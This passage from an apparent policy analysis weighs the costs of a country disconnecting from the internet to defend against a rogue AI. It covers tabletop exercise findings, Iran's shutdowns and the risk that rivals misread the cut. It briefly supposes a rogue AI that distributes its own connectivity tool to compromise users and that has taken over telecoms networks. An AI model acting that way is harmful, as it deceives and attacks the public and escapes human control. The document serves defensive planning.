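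Isolation may make some people easier to attack. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* reports that poor connections pushed Iranians towards informal ways of getting online, which exposed them to more phishing. A rogue AI could offer its own tool for getting online, and desperate users might install it without checking who made it.

Contact with other governments would become harder too. Most international phone calls now travel over the same cables as internet traffic, and embassies use the internet for routine work. In one run of the exercise, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecoms network anyway, and asked for a separate, trusted means of communication. A country would need to set one up before cutting itself off, because doing so afterwards would require the links it had just closed.

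### What RAND's players weighed

The players' concerns about emergency measures also apply to cutting a country off from the internet, though they did not discuss it. They expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, but when they asked how large these would be, nobody could tell them. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, because a shutdown that protected a hospital's computers could still leave it without supplies.

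The players' hardest problem was deciding whom they were fighting. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to discourage Chinese action around Taiwan. They thought it would be very difficult to do that while also cooperating with China against a rogue AI. A government that cut its country off before anyone had identified the attacker would face a similar problem, because it could not confidently tell its rivals what the cut was for.

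Players in every run wanted a back channel to Beijing that was already familiar to both sides. They also asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. The players were about 50 people, mostly analysts and officials, in two-hour sessions, so their views show what such people would worry about rather than what a government would do.

### Could an enemy mistake the cut for an attack?

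OSW has suggested that Russia might reduce its foreign links before escalating against NATO. If Russia cut itself off, some NATO analysts would therefore take it as a sign of coming war, even if Moscow said it was protecting itself from an AI.

The cut would also make that explanation harder to check. Foreign intelligence services would still have satellites, but they would lose social media posts from near military bases and perhaps access to some of the computers they had hacked. An enemy about to lose its access to a power grid or a command network might use that access while it still could.

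No state is known to have mistaken an internet shutdown for preparation for an attack, so the evidence for this risk comes from analogy. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which included new message formats and periods of radio silence. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the danger had been serious, though some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

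A government could reduce the risk by telling its rivals before it disconnected from the internet and by leaving dedicated hotlines open, but this works only if they answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Which costs can preparation lower?

Iran's two shutdowns of 2026 give a rough idea of how much money a working domestic network saves. According to the ministry report in Financial Tribune, businesses lost about 20 trillion tomans in the 238 hours of complete shutdown in January, or 2 trillion a day. During the wartime shutdown they lost 0.4 trillion a day, a fifth as much. The ministry attributes the smaller losses to the domestic network, which kept electronic banking, messaging, transport apps and online health services running. Many large companies had also moved their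 databases to Iranian data centres after January.

The true saving may be smaller. The ministry is responsible for the network it was praising, and firms may have had less left to lose in March than in January. Its figures also cover digital and telecoms businesses but leave out the small sellers and exporters who depended on customers they could reach only through foreign platforms.

Preparation helps most with services whose users and computers can all be inside the country, such as payments, government websites, hospital records and emergency alerts. A national certificate authority, domestic copies of important software, and AI models running on local machines would reduce some of the other disruption. Stored software updates would help until somebody found a new flaw.

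Foreign trade would still suffer, because a domestic network cannot connect an exporter to a buyer abroad. It also cannot replace foreign experts, allied intelligence or a satellite company's help at the front. Preparation might even make a rival more likely to misread the country's intentions. A rival that had watched the country rehearse isolation for years would know that the country could keep its economy running during a war, and might conclude that it was about to start one.
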